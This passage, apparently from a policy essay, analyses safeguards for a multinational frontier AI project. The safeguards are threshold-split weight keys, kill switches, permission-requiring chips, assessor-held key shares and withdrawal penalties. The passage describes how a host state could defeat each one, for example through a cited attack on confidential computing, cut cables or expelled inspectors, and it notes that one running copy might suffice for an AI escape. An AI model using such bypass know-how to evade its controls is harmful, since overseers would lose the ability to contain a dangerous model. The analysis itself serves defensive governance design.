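However, a divided key does not protect a model that is already running, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. In the opening example, the assessors have been testing the model in a sealed environment, so the members must already have unlocked it. The host could copy the weights from the machines running the model, or plug in a network cable.

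Chipmakers sell a partial defence called *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack on it called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. They could also use stolen keys to make unprotected work on an Nvidia AI chip look protected. A host government would have much more money, and nobody could stop it from opening the servers.

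The lock would also have to be in place before training began. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model as they train it, and the lock would never cover a copy that the host made before encryption.

### Kill switches

Forethought would give the leaders of every founding member a kill switch. Cutting power remotely needs only ordinary engineering, but a host that controlled the building could block the signal or reconnect the power. A switch that destroyed the chips would do more lasting damage, but only if the host hadn't already found and removed it.

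If any founder can use the shutdown switch alone, each can also use it to apply pressure in unrelated disputes. If each of the nine founders independently had a 2 per cent chance of misusing the switch in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year would be about 17 per cent. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce the chance of a wrongful shutdown to about 1 per cent, but a single cautious government could no longer stop a dangerous model.

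Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches. It suggests instead that each founder own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy that share. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. If the other founders owned and destroyed the rest, the United States would need about twice as long for the next training run, but it could still use any finished model it had a copy of.

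### Chips that need permission

A kill switch works only if its signal reaches the chips. Scher and colleagues mention another option, in which manufacturers build locks into new AI chips that shut them down unless several governments keep approving their operation. This applies a reversed default to hardware, since a host that cut the cable would lose permission to continue. If each approval lasted 30 days and the next training run took 90 days, a host that seized the chips just after a renewal could complete at most a third of the run.

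Such chips are not ready for this use. Scher and colleagues list tamper-resistant controls among the technologies governments should develop, and Hastings-Woodhouse also treats them as a research goal. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring. Until it improves, they would rely on on-site inspectors or keep the chips switched off. But a host planning to seize the data centre would presumably expel the inspectors first, as North Korea did.

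They also describe using slow cables between chips as a simpler limit. These can prevent large training runs because, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A host could replace the cables, though any inspectors still on site would probably notice. New training methods might also work with slower connections.

A licence that covered only training would not stop the step in the opening example, because that model is already trained. Running a model also does not take many chips. The 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 25 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to one byte per weight, it would fit on 13, and Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only above 16. Running many copies at once would take far more chips, but one copy might be enough for an escape.

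| Lock | If the host controls the site | If the host made an earlier copy | If members collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided key | Protects stored weights but not a running model | Fails | Any six of nine can unlock the weights |
| Kill switch | The host can disconnect it | Cannot reach a copy elsewhere | Works if one holder outside the group can act alone |
| Chip licence | Works only if the host can't tamper with the chips | Stops the copy on licensed chips, if the licence covers running models | Fails if the group can issue approvals |

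Combining the locks would help against a host acting alone, because the host would need both the weights and chips that could run them. It would help much less against collusion if the same six governments could both release the key and approve the licences.

### A lock that needs the assessors

To guard against collusion, the project could make the key to the weights the sum of two random numbers. It would split one number among the nine governments so that any six could recover it, and split the other among nine assessors in the same way. Neither group could unlock the weights without the other, and the assessors would withhold their number after a negative verdict.

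Even if all nine governments voted for an override, the weights would stay locked until six assessors cooperated. Nobody would have to ask a court to suspend the override or persuade an official to enforce the verdict. Governments that still wanted the model would have to coerce the assessors, steal their shares or break the hardware.

Any four assessors could keep a safe model locked for as long as they liked, even after every elected government had decided to accept the risk. The assessors would also be more tempting targets, since a government could arrest those on its territory and demand their shares. If four shares were lost, for example in a fire, the model would stay locked permanently.

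The project could reduce this power by also dividing the assessors' number among the governments, with eight of the nine needed to recover it. Normal approval would then take six governments and six assessors, while an override would take eight governments. The mathematics could enforce the eight-government requirement but not a waiting period, because eight governments could combine their shares immediately. If members left, the project would have to keep the thresholds at six and eight governments. Lowering them to fit a smaller membership would let a government weaken the lock by driving cautious members out.

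A key held by the assessors would have the same weakness as one held by governments. Once they had released their number for a laboratory test, they would have no control over that copy. They would have more control with short licences for particular uses, which they would renew as their tests continued. But those licences depend on secure chips, the least mature part of the system.

### Making departure expensive

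A determined host could probably defeat today's locks, so the project would also need to ensure that seizure would leave the host worse off. Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Forethought chose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders because of their place in this supply chain. It left out Taiwan to make Chinese membership more likely, so the founders could cut off the supply of ASML's machines but would need Taiwan's help to cut off TSMC's chips.

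Losing supplies would hurt a host slowly. If chips last five years and wear out at an even rate, the host would still have 80 per cent of them after a year. It could also stockpile chips before leaving, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would let their council limit annual production. The threat of losing supplies would therefore do more to deter a government planning a long race on its own than one that wanted to use an existing model immediately.

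Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing state must surrender its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. They know of no earlier withdrawal clause that goes as far. They also admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. Their last resort is force, including military strikes on AI hardware, which would be dangerous to use against a nuclear power.

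A long notice period can still help if the departing government wants to look law-abiding, as the United States did when it waited a year to leave WHO. The treaty should keep every negative verdict binding during that time and cut off the departing member's access to new weights on the day it gives notice. The member should keep receiving safety reports, because a cautious member may be leaving in protest at an override and would still need to know about the danger.

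Members that leave could also forfeit their investment. In the earlier example, State B expected to gain 1.94 by going ahead with a model that had a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. B would not profit from leaving to run the model if it lost a deposit worth more than that. But if fear of a rival doubled the value B placed on success, from 4 to 8, its expected gain would rise to 5.86, and the deposit would have to be about three times as large.

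Under Forethought's plan, the United States would provide 52 per cent of the investment and host half the computing power. If it seized those machines, it would recover almost everything it had paid for, and perhaps the model too. It would lose something by leaving only if it had placed a separate deposit in another member's territory before training began. The WHO case shows the need for such a deposit, because after the United States had left, WHO could only threaten to suspend the country's vote.
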